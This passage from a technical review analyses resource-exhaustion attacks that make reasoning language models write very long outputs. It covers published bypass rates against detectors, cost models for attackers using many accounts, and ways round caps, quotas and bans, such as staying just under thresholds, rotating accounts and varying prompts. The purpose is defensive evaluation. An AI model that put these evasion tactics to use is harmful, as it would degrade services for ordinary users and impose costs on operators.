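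Suppose an assistant normally takes 5 seconds to complete a task, spends 90% of that time on generation and must answer within 30 seconds. To make it miss the deadline, an attack has to slow generation by a factor of more than about 6.6. If generation time grows in proportion to output length, an attacker limited to 6.2 times the normal length could not make the assistant miss its deadline, but one allowed 13.3 times could.

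When each stage has its own threshold, total output can also grow by more than any single threshold allows. If an agent may make three times its usual number of calls, and each call may be three times its usual length, the task can generate nine times its usual output without crossing either threshold. Gu and colleagues warn about attacks in which every stage stays just under its own threshold while the total overloads the system.

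### Detectors that ReasoningBomb passed

ReasoningBomb trains a model to write short natural-language puzzles that make reasoning models produce very long reasoning. The attack doesn't aim for a detection threshold. Liu and colleagues tested whether detectors caught it when the target was Qwen3-32B. The input check flagged a prompt if its perplexity was too high or if GPT-4o classified it as meant to cause excessive reasoning. The output check applied GPT-4o to the first 2,000 tokens of the response, because waiting for the full response would let the attack finish.

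| Prompts | Flagged by input check | Flagged by output check | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio (computed gibberish) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS (long, fluent prompts) | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Puzzles from an untrained reasoning model | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| ReasoningBomb | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

ReasoningBomb's bypass rates were therefore 99.8% for the input check, 98.7% for the output check and 98.4% for the two combined.

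The output check flagged the attack only slightly more often than it flagged competition mathematics. The 1.1% rate for AIME 2024 may represent a single answer, since three runs of its 30 problems give 90 answers. GPT-4o could not distinguish an attacker's puzzle from a hard question by its opening, and it is unclear whether anyone could. Puzzles from a model with no attack training passed the check almost as easily and still produced about 12,400 tokens each. Most of the evasion seems to come from using puzzles, and the training mainly made the answers longer.

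The detectors checked for suspicious text and did not count tokens. An operator who counted tokens would have flagged the attack answers, which averaged nearly 20,000 tokens in this test, but would also have flagged many legitimate proofs.

### What a cap does to the same attack

A cap has no bypass rate because an attacker can't exceed it. Staying under the cap makes the attack smaller. Liu and colleagues measured how much smaller by simulating a service with four different caps, where 10% of requests were attacks and the rest were SimpleQA questions.

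If attacks make up a share p of requests and take a share s of computing time, each attack request uses

s(1 − p) / (p(1 − s))

times as much time as an ordinary one. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.643, this is 0.5787/0.0357, or about 16.

| Cap (tokens) | Attackers' share of computing time | Time per attack request, relative to an ordinary one | Ordinary requests per minute, without → with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
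| 4,000 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 9.65 → 6.90 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 8.52 → 4.28 |

Lowering the cap from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens reduced the resources each attack request used by nearly four fifths, but ordinary users still lost 28.5% of their throughput at the lowest cap.

The factor of 16 somewhat overstates the attack's effect. If attackers take 64.3% of the time, ordinary throughput should fall by 64.3%, but it fell by only 49.8%. The figures are consistent only if ordinary requests happened to be faster in the attacked run, at about 5 seconds each instead of 7. An attack request took about 11.5 times as long as a 7-second ordinary request. With only 100 requests in the sample, a few slow answers could account for the difference.

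Two features of the simulation also favour the attacker. The server handled one request at a time, so every long answer blocked the queue. The ordinary traffic was all short factual questions. The same attack would have had a factor closer to two against a stream of AIME problems.

Liu and colleagues argue that caps of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens are often impractical for reasoning models because they truncate legitimate reasoning. In their data, the average AIME answer is longer than either cap allows, so a service for mathematicians could not use either one without cutting off legitimate answers.

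### ThinkTrap

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from LoopLLM's) studies an attacker who can see only a service's answers. The attack searches for prompts that make a particular model write as much as possible. On several commercial and open models, the search needed about 10,000 tokens of queries to find a prompt that produced more than 4,000 tokens. On the others, it needed up to 100,000. The example costs ranged from $0.02 to $0.44.

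Prompts prepared on one distilled DeepSeek model often worked on models trained on the same reasoning data, but they transferred poorly to unrelated models, where they usually produced fewer than 800 tokens. An attacker therefore has to repeat the search for each kind of target, but the search is cheap enough that this is no obstacle.

Li and colleagues then sent an 8-billion-parameter model on four older consumer GPUs ten attack prompts per minute, a rate they chose to stay within common request limits. Memory ran out after about 80 prompts. Capping output at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, a cap of 256 still left the service noticeably slower, and only a cap of 128 kept it stable. They conclude that a cap strict enough to stop the attack would be useless in practice.

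That conclusion depends heavily on the hardware. Ten 256-token answers per minute come to 43 tokens per second, and ten 128-token answers come to 21. The server seems to have started slowing down somewhere between those two rates, so a few ordinary users asking for one-page answers would also have slowed it down. The test shows that a cap can't protect a server with almost no spare capacity, but it provides little evidence about the right cap for a larger one.

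The tests of other defenses used a more realistic setup, a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend accelerators. One defense counted repeated four-token sequences in a sliding window and stopped answers that repeated too much. It delayed the collapse of the service by only a few tens of attack prompts, because the answers repeated ideas in different words. It also reduced throughput from the start. Counting sequences takes very little computation, so the slowdown may come from the detector's implementation. The researchers reported no false-positive rate.

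The other defense, resource-aware scheduling, worked much better. Each request could generate 1,024 tokens before the server saved its state and moved it to the back of the queue. The paper also describes the scheduler as terminating requests at a limit, but the conference slides, *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describe time slices. An attacker gains little by staying under 1,024 tokens, because longer answers are still allowed and are only delayed while other requests run.

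The scheduler also interrupts legitimate long answers. A 20,000-token code file needs 20 slices, so it goes back to the queue 19 times. Li and colleagues report a significant loss of throughput for tasks such as mathematical problem solving. They also warn that the scheduler becomes congested when several attackers send long requests at once, although they tested it against only one attacking user. They still argue that every large service should use this kind of scheduling, which seems right given the alternatives they tested.

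### What the attack costs the attacker

A surviving factor of six doesn't mean that the attack is worth the effort. If an attacker has m accounts and each can use at most Q tokens in some period, the attack can impose at most mQ tokens, however clever the prompts are. Let a be the price of an account and h the harm done by each token. The attack is worthwhile only if

mQh > ma, or Qh > a.

The number of accounts cancels out. If one account causes less harm than it costs, a thousand accounts have the same problem.

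Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and allows 1,000 messages, and generating a million tokens costs the provider $1.50. At ReasoningBomb's average of 18,759 tokens per answer, one account uses 18.8 million tokens, which cost the provider about $28. The attacker pays $20 to cause the provider a net loss of $8. If a threshold limits each answer to 4,096 tokens, the account uses only about $6 of compute and the provider makes a profit. In this case, a threshold that still allows sixfold inflation is enough to stop the attack from causing a financial loss.

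Free accounts change this result, since a can be close to zero. Delay changes it too, because the harm per token is no longer constant. For example, a server that can generate 2,000 tokens per second might generate 1,400 on an ordinary afternoon. If each account's quota refills at 10 tokens per second, 30 attacking accounts use half of the spare capacity and other users notice little. With more than 60, the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts. The harm now depends heavily on the number of accounts, and halving the refill rate doubles the number the attacker needs. To overload a provider with a thousand such servers, an attacker would need about 60,000 accounts.

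Modest amplification can do disproportionate damage near that limit. In the GateDrain study of image recognition, Gu and colleagues report that the attack raised demand on the cloud model by a factor of 2.16. The slowest 1% of legitimate requests took between 2.26 and 12.8 times as long, depending on how irregularly requests arrived.

*Chatter Attack* simulates a service whose quota would quickly stop a single account but does not stop an attacker with many. Miao and colleagues gave their attacker 20 accounts and five network addresses. Each account had a $5 trial budget, enough for about 100,000 output tokens, so mQ was 2 million tokens. The test lasted 3,000 seconds, with a request every two to four seconds. A tenth of the requests, or about 100, were attacks. At 10,000 to 15,000 tokens each, the attacks needed 1 to 1.5 million tokens, which was within the combined budget. A single account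 would have run out after seven to ten attack requests. To restrain all 20, the operator would have had to cut the trial budget to well under $4 per account.

An attacker who pays by the token and requests ten answers of 4,096 tokens every minute would use about 2.5 million tokens an hour. At the DeepSeek-R1 price implied by ThinkTrap's cost figures, the attacker would pay the provider about $5 an hour. A business could easily afford that to slow down a competitor hosted on a small server.

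### Detection across many requests

Cumulative detection looks for accounts whose answers are always long, which is unusual, whereas a single long answer proves nothing. Over twenty requests, an attacker who stays just under the threshold every time would have twenty answers among the longest 5%. If each of an ordinary user's answers had an independent 5% chance of being that long, only about three ordinary accounts in a million would have eight or more such answers out of twenty.

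The trouble is that answers from one person aren't independent. Someone who transcribes documents gets long answers every day. Over many requests, luck averages out and the differences between users remain, so the same formula applies with σ replaced by the spread of users' average lengths. Suppose the operator flags the 1% of accounts with the longest average answers:

| Share of the variation that comes from differences between users | Spread between users | Factor left |
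|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Half | 0.71 | 4.0 |
| A quarter | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Cumulative detection therefore helps most when people use a service in similar ways. It also gives the operator time to check a flagged account, for example by asking the customer what the long answers are for. Doing this for each request would be impractical.

Miao and colleagues tested a rule that blocks an account or address for 600 seconds after three consecutive outputs of more than 5,000 tokens. An attacker can avoid it by keeping every output just under 5,000 tokens, or by mixing in enough short requests that three long outputs never come in a row. Mixing in short requests would not get around a rule based on the account's total tokens.

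*Inducing Overthink* (2026), which describes another attack on reasoning models, proposes token limits for each user or session that adjust to the estimated complexity of the reasoning. Such a limit would still need a fixed maximum, as would an adaptive reasoning budget for a single request.

Account rotation weakens all of these rules because each new account starts without a history. In the simulation by Miao and colleagues, 20 accounts shared about 100 attack requests over 3,000 seconds, so each account sent one every 600 seconds on average. A 600-second ban would make an account miss about one turn. Rotation across addresses returned the load to roughly what it was without defenses.

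Even so, cumulative detection limits how much an attacker can get from each account. If the operator closes an account after 20 suspicious answers of 4,096 tokens, the attacker gets about 82,000 tokens from it. Those tokens are worth 12 cents at $1.50 per million, or $4.10 at the $50 per million implied by Miao and colleagues' trial budgets. Requiring a phone check or a small deposit could cost the attacker more than that per account, though it would also deter some honest customers.

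The operator can try to link accounts through shared payment details, addresses or near-identical prompts. Without a reward for variety, ReasoningBomb's trained model wrote almost the same puzzle every time, with an average similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. With the reward, similarity fell to 0.54. Matching prompts would therefore catch a careless attacker, but probably not one who trains the model to vary its puzzles.

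### How few defenses have faced an adaptive attacker

Gu and colleagues write that no defense in their survey had been tested against an adaptive latency attacker. Their own comparison table includes a partial exception, the GateDrain study, in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve image-preprocessing methods. Otherwise, researchers tested these defenses against attacks designed without the defense in mind. The resulting detection rates apply only to those attacks, and an attacker who has read about a defense may evade it much more often.

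The attackers in *ReasoningBomb*, *ThinkTrap* and *Chatter Attack* all try to make answers as long as possible, and none tries to hold them just below a known limit. The detectors they evade are also fairly simple. *Chatter Attack* rotates accounts to get around quotas and bans, but this doesn't change the length of the answers. No published experiment in this group confirms the surviving factors calculated above, so they are only estimates of what a careful attacker could achieve.

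A better test would set a fixed false-positive rate on real traffic, including requests from users who need long answers, and let the attacker study the defense before choosing prompts. It would report how many tokens each account could make the model generate before the operator stopped it, and how those tokens affected other users' waiting times. Gu and colleagues ask for some of this, including a stated attacker budget and a measure of the effect on the whole system.

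Hard caps need this kind of test less than detectors do, because their bound holds regardless of how the attacker behaves. Gu and colleagues prefer enforced limits partly because an attacker can exploit any detector's tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms.

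## The defenses compared in one simulated service

Most studies of these defenses use different models, servers and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Miao and colleagues tested eleven defenses against one attack on one simulated service. Their Chatter Attack makes a reasoning model keep rechecking its work in different wording each time, so the output is long but doesn't repeat word for word.

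### The setup and results

The service ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, under vLLM on one A800 GPU. It received about 1,000 requests over 3,000 seconds. About 100 came from an attacker with 20 accounts and five network addresses, and the rest were short requests from 200 ordinary accounts. The researchers also tested some defenses against an attacker with a single account or address.

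They turned on one defense at a time. Speed in the table appears to be the rate at which a single request receives tokens.

| Defense | Setting | Running requests | Cache use | Time to first token (ms) | Speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 2.2 | 0.1% | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defense | – | 17.4 | 17.3% | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Output cap | 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 3.0% | 30.0 | 71.3 |
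| Rate limit per account | 20 requests and 10,000 tokens per minute | 16.4 | 16.3% | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynamic batching | 256 to 512 requests at once | 13.9 | 13.1% | 39.0 | 58.3 |
| Priority by reputation | Account age, past output lengths, violations | 15.6 | 14.0% | 27.0 | 56.3 |
| Early termination | Signs of self-doubt, or length (no threshold given) | 26.0 | 43.8% | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| Spend cap, one account | $5, about 100,000 output tokens | 13.2 | 15.0% | 33.3 | 64.5 |
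| Spend cap, 20 accounts | Same | 15.6 | 15.9% | 53.8 | 45.8 |
| Address block, one address | 600 seconds after three consecutive outputs over 5,000 tokens | 7.4 | 7.6% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| Address block, five addresses | Same | 19.3 | 18.7% | 43.8 | 52.9 |
| Account throttling, one account | Apparently the same rule | 10.2 | 10.5% | 42.1 | 55.1 |
| Account throttling, 20 accounts | Same | 14.3 | 14.1% | 43.8 | 52.7 |
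| Prompt perplexity filter | No threshold given | 11.0 | 11.3% | 38.8 | 58.8 |
| Loop detection | Repeated 4-gram ratio over 50%, or text that compresses more than tenfold | 9.1 | 9.2% | 39.6 | 58.6 |
| Reasoning judge | A 7-billion-parameter model reads finished reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% | 31.4 | 67.5 |

### Checking the baseline

In a steady system, the average number of running requests equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. Without an attack, one request arrives every three seconds and an average of 2.2 are running, so each takes an average of 6.6 seconds. At 78.8 tokens per second, that is about 520 tokens per request.

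This calculation also roughly reproduces the result for the output cap. An attack answer of 8,192 tokens takes 115 seconds, so one attack every 30 seconds keeps an average of 3.8 running. Ordinary requests add 2.2, for a total of 6.0, compared with the reported 6.2.

The load reported for the undefended service is inconsistent with the reported answer lengths. Miao and colleagues write that attack answers averaged 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, which should produce between 8 and 11 running requests. The reported 17.4 would require about 27,000 tokens per attack answer, but their stated generation limit was 16,384. If the undefended figure is too high, most of the defenses look more effective than they were. The cap may have reduced the load by about a third rather than two thirds.

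### Defenses that had nothing to act on

Three of the runs used limits that the attack probably never reached. Each of the 20 accounts sent about one attack request every ten minutes, far below the limit of 20 per minute. One answer generated at 60 tokens per second adds 3,600 tokens per minute, also well under the limit of 10,000.

Dynamic batching changed how many requests the server could run at once, but even the lower limit of 256 was about ten times the highest number in the table.

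The spend cap was also too high to affect an attacker with 20 accounts. Each account would use only 50,000 to 75,000 tokens on its five attack requests.

These runs give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. The number of running requests ranged from 13.9 to 16.4, and the time to first token ranged from 39.0 to 53.8 milliseconds. The first token took 14 milliseconds longer with a spend cap that no account reached than with no defense, even though such a cap can't slow a service down. Miao and colleagues report one figure per setting without error bars, so differences of this size are weak evidence about any defense.

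Priority by reputation had the shortest wait of any defense, at 27.0 milliseconds. Miao and colleagues judge it a failure because 15.6 requests were still running, but priority is supposed to change the order of work, not the amount. More than 80% of the cache was free, so the scheduler probably had few waiting requests to reorder, and the shorter wait may be due to chance.

### Blocks, bans and a puzzling spend cap

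Blocking a single address works about as well as expected from its rule. At 12,500 tokens per answer, the attacker's third long answer finishes after about 270 seconds, and nine attacks have started by then. The 600-second block then stops the next 20. This removes about two thirds of the attack load, which matches the drop from 17.4 to 7.4 running requests.

With five addresses, each address sends an attack only every 150 seconds. The rule should still block about half of the attacks, but the reported load was slightly higher than with no defense. One possible reason is that some attack answers were under 5,000 tokens, and a single answer that short resets the count of consecutive long ones. In a separate test on GSM8K, the same version of the attack produced answers averaging 7,847 tokens, but their lengths varied so widely that many must have been much shorter.

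The result for the spend cap on a single account is harder to explain. If one account sends all the attacks, it should use up its 100,000 tokens within about seven minutes, even if the server deducts tokens only after each answer finishes. An average of about three requests, including the ordinary ones, should then have been running over the whole test. The reported average of 13.2 would imply about 2.1 million attack tokens, or 21 times the cap.

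The server may not have enforced the spend cap as described, or Miao and colleagues may have averaged only the period before it took effect. They say only that the cap is a partial defense against one account. Their result is therefore poor evidence that an enforced cap would fail against a single account.

### Detectors

The loop detector examined only finished answers and banned an account for 600 seconds after three flags. It raised only ten flags and banned three accounts during the test, because the model kept changing its wording. Its threshold was fairly strict, since the ten-row price list described earlier, with a repeated 4-gram ratio of 61%, would have triggered it.

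Each ban makes an attacker miss about one request, so three bans would prevent about three of the 100 attacks, too few to explain the drop from 17.4 running requests to 9.1. The 9.1 is also within the range of 8 to 11 calculated for a service with no defense, which is another reason to doubt the undefended figure of 17.4.

The reasoning judge used the same ban rule. Even a perfect judge could block only two of each account's five requests, because an account is banned only after three flagged answers. This would reduce the attack load by at most 40%, but the reported drop to 6.2 running requests requires a reduction of about 74%. The judge also has to read thousands of tokens per attack, and Miao and colleagues don't report how much compute that takes.

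The perplexity filter left 11.0 running requests. Chatter Attack puts a short computed string in front of an ordinary question, so its prompts should be easier to detect than the fluent puzzles of ReasoningBomb. Without knowing the filter's threshold or the share of prompts it rejected, we can't tell whether perplexity is a poor signal here or the threshold was too lenient.

### Why early termination appeared to backfire

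Early termination had the worst results on every measure. Miao and colleagues attribute this to new attacks taking up the freed capacity.

That explanation doesn't fit their setup. Requests arrived on a fixed schedule however busy the server was, and the undefended server had most of its cache free, so attacks were not waiting for space. Stopping some of them early should have left fewer running. If the attacker's software resubmitted stopped requests, more could be running at once, but each would be shorter and use less memory. Instead, cache use per running request was about 70% higher than with no defense.

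Even if the early-termination rule never stopped an answer, answers of 16,384 tokens at the reported speed would give about 16 running requests, not 26. A software fault or a different workload in that run seems more likely than an effect of the rule, so the result gives operators little reason to reject early termination.

### PD3F and requests for brevity

Miao and colleagues tested three more defenses by measuring answer lengths, without simulating a service. CCoT and Chain of Draft both instruct the model to reason briefly. PD3F is the framework that combines reputation-based scheduling with soft stopping. These results are for the stronger version of the attack, which uses full access to the model:

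| Defense | GSM8K, mean tokens | GSM8K, accuracy | MATH-500, mean tokens | MATH-500, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 | 99.4% | 1,271 | 92.5% |
| Attack, no defense | 13,346 | 70.4% | 9,578 | 16.4% |
| CCoT | 7,809 | 25.3% | 8,281 | 6.8% |
| Chain of Draft | 5,088 | 34.6% | 4,819 | 7.3% |
| PD3F | 6,698 | 55.9% | 5,092 | 14.9% |

PD3F halved the mean answer length on GSM8K, but the answers were still nearly 16 times as long as without an attack. Chain of Draft shortened them more, to 12 times the ordinary length, but also reduced accuracy more. The lower accuracy matters to someone who unknowingly submits a planted document, though not to attackers who send their own requests. The researchers didn't apply the three defenses to ordinary questions in this test, so the results don't show how the defenses would affect other users.

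The test also leaves out half of PD3F, which Zhang and colleagues designed as a two-stage defense. It measures the length of individual answers, not whether PD3F's scheduling protects other users. PD3F's soft limit also depends on an account's record, so an attacker who keeps opening new accounts might get longer answers than the 6,698-token average.

### How much harm the attack did

Miao and colleagues conclude that no policy can completely eliminate the threat. Their data support this in the narrow sense that no defense returned every measure to its no-attack level. That standard is hard to meet, because any attack request the server accepts will use some computation.

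The effect on ordinary users was small even without a defense. The wait for the first token rose by 18 milliseconds, which a person wouldn't notice, and a 520-token answer took about 8.6 seconds instead of 6.6. The cache-filling attack by Wang and colleagues made users wait 11 seconds for the first token on a model of similar size. With the output cap, Chatter Attack lengthened the wait for the first token by 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by about 10%.

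If cache use grows in proportion to the number of attack requests, filling the cache would take about six times as many with no defense and about 33 times as many under the 8,192-token cap. Both estimates are probably too high, because generation slows as load rises, so each request holds its memory for longer. In other runs, Miao and colleagues raised the attack's share of traffic as high as 100%, which caused severe congestion.

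The attack is also weaker on some commercial models. Reusing strings computed on smaller models raised mean output on GSM8K from 363 to 798 tokens for OpenAI's o3 and from 854 to 1,060 for DeepSeek-R1. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the black-box version multiplied mean GSM8K output by nearly 12, from 240 to 2,860 tokens, but multiplied output on three harder benchmarks by only 2.6 to 3.2.

The attack's designers also chose the defenses' settings, and they call the thresholds highly realistic. But the spend cap allowed each attacking account more tokens than it needed, while the average ordinary account used only about 2,300 tokens in the whole test. A much lower cap would have easily separated the two groups. However, the ordinary traffic included no novelists, programmers or people transcribing documents, so the test can't show how many legitimate users a lower spend cap would block, or how many legitimate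 answers an 8,192-token cap would cut short.

### Which defenses might work together

Miao and colleagues encourage providers to combine safeguards, including length limits, rate limits and anomaly detection, but they didn't test any combination, so the rest of this discussion is inference from how the defenses work.

An output cap and a token quota per account should complement each other, because the cap limits the length of each answer and the quota limits how many long answers an account can get. They would not have done so at the simulation's settings, because an account's five capped answers use 40,960 tokens, well below the spend cap. With a quota of 20,000 tokens per account for the test period, the 20 attacking accounts could generate at most 400,000 tokens, compared with about 819,000 under the output cap alone. The number of running requests would fall from about six to about four.

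This quota would barely affect the simulation's ordinary accounts, but someone transcribing a long document would need a larger one. The quota would also protect the service less with each new account the attacker opened.

Fair scheduling would probably add little at the load in this simulation, but it could matter a lot once the cache fills. Capping answer length would also help it by reducing the congestion that Li and colleagues expect when several attackers send requests at once. The scheduler should measure usage by tokens already generated instead of relying on predicted length, because attackers can exploit such predictions. *Jumping the Line* (2026) examines this kind of attack.

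A loop detector that runs during generation would add almost no protection against Chatter Attack, but it is useful alongside a cap because a service also faces attacks that cause literal loops.

Combining defenses with the same weakness would help much less. Spend caps, address blocks and account bans all weaken when an attacker rotates identities. Perplexity filters, loop detectors and reasoning judges all classify text, and each adds its own false alarms. If three detectors each flag 1% of legitimate requests, together they could flag up to 3%. Liu and colleagues found that pairing an input check with an output check did little against ReasoningBomb.

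### Tests of layered defenses

No one appears to have independently tested a layered defense against output inflation. In their survey, Gu and colleagues found no defense that anyone had evaluated end to end, which they define as following an attack through at least two different stages and measuring both resource use and the final outcome. The nearest examples come mostly from computer vision.

TrackShield protects software that follows objects from one video frame to the next. It combines a hard limit on the number of objects with a detector that removes suspicious ones. The limit alone provided most of the protection, reducing the tracking time per frame under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. The full system reduced it to 6.3. On ordinary video, the detector's most aggressive setting reduced a standard score for tracking accuracy from 57.2 to 14.7. TrackShield's developers didn't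 test an attack adapted to the defense.

Bounded Escalation, the defense against GateDrain described earlier, also combines several controls. Its optional global limit cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests to 85 milliseconds by rejecting about half of the legitimate unauthenticated requests. Without the limit, the defense rejected 2.8% of them.

Gu and colleagues also describe AESOP, a study that tested batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds in a system of several models. With these defenses, the attack caused lost data or a collapse in throughput instead of delays.

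For language models, the closest example is *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026), an input filter with three layers. It compares each prompt with known attacks, searches it for known attack strings, and then uses a language model to judge it. When an attack gets through, other models analyse it and update the filter. SHIELD's F1 score was 100% against the fluent prompts of AutoDoS, compared with 36.5% for a perplexity filter. On EOGen, which mixes gibberish with ordinary text, the perplexity filter scored slightly higher, at 95.8% against 95.3%.

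These results cover detection, not server load, and the system includes no quotas or scheduling for the service it protects. Its layers save time only when an early one catches an attack. A legitimate prompt has to pass all three, which take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. If the server waits for the verdict before answering, every ordinary user waits almost 1.8 seconds longer, about 100 times the delay that Chatter Attack caused on the undefended server.
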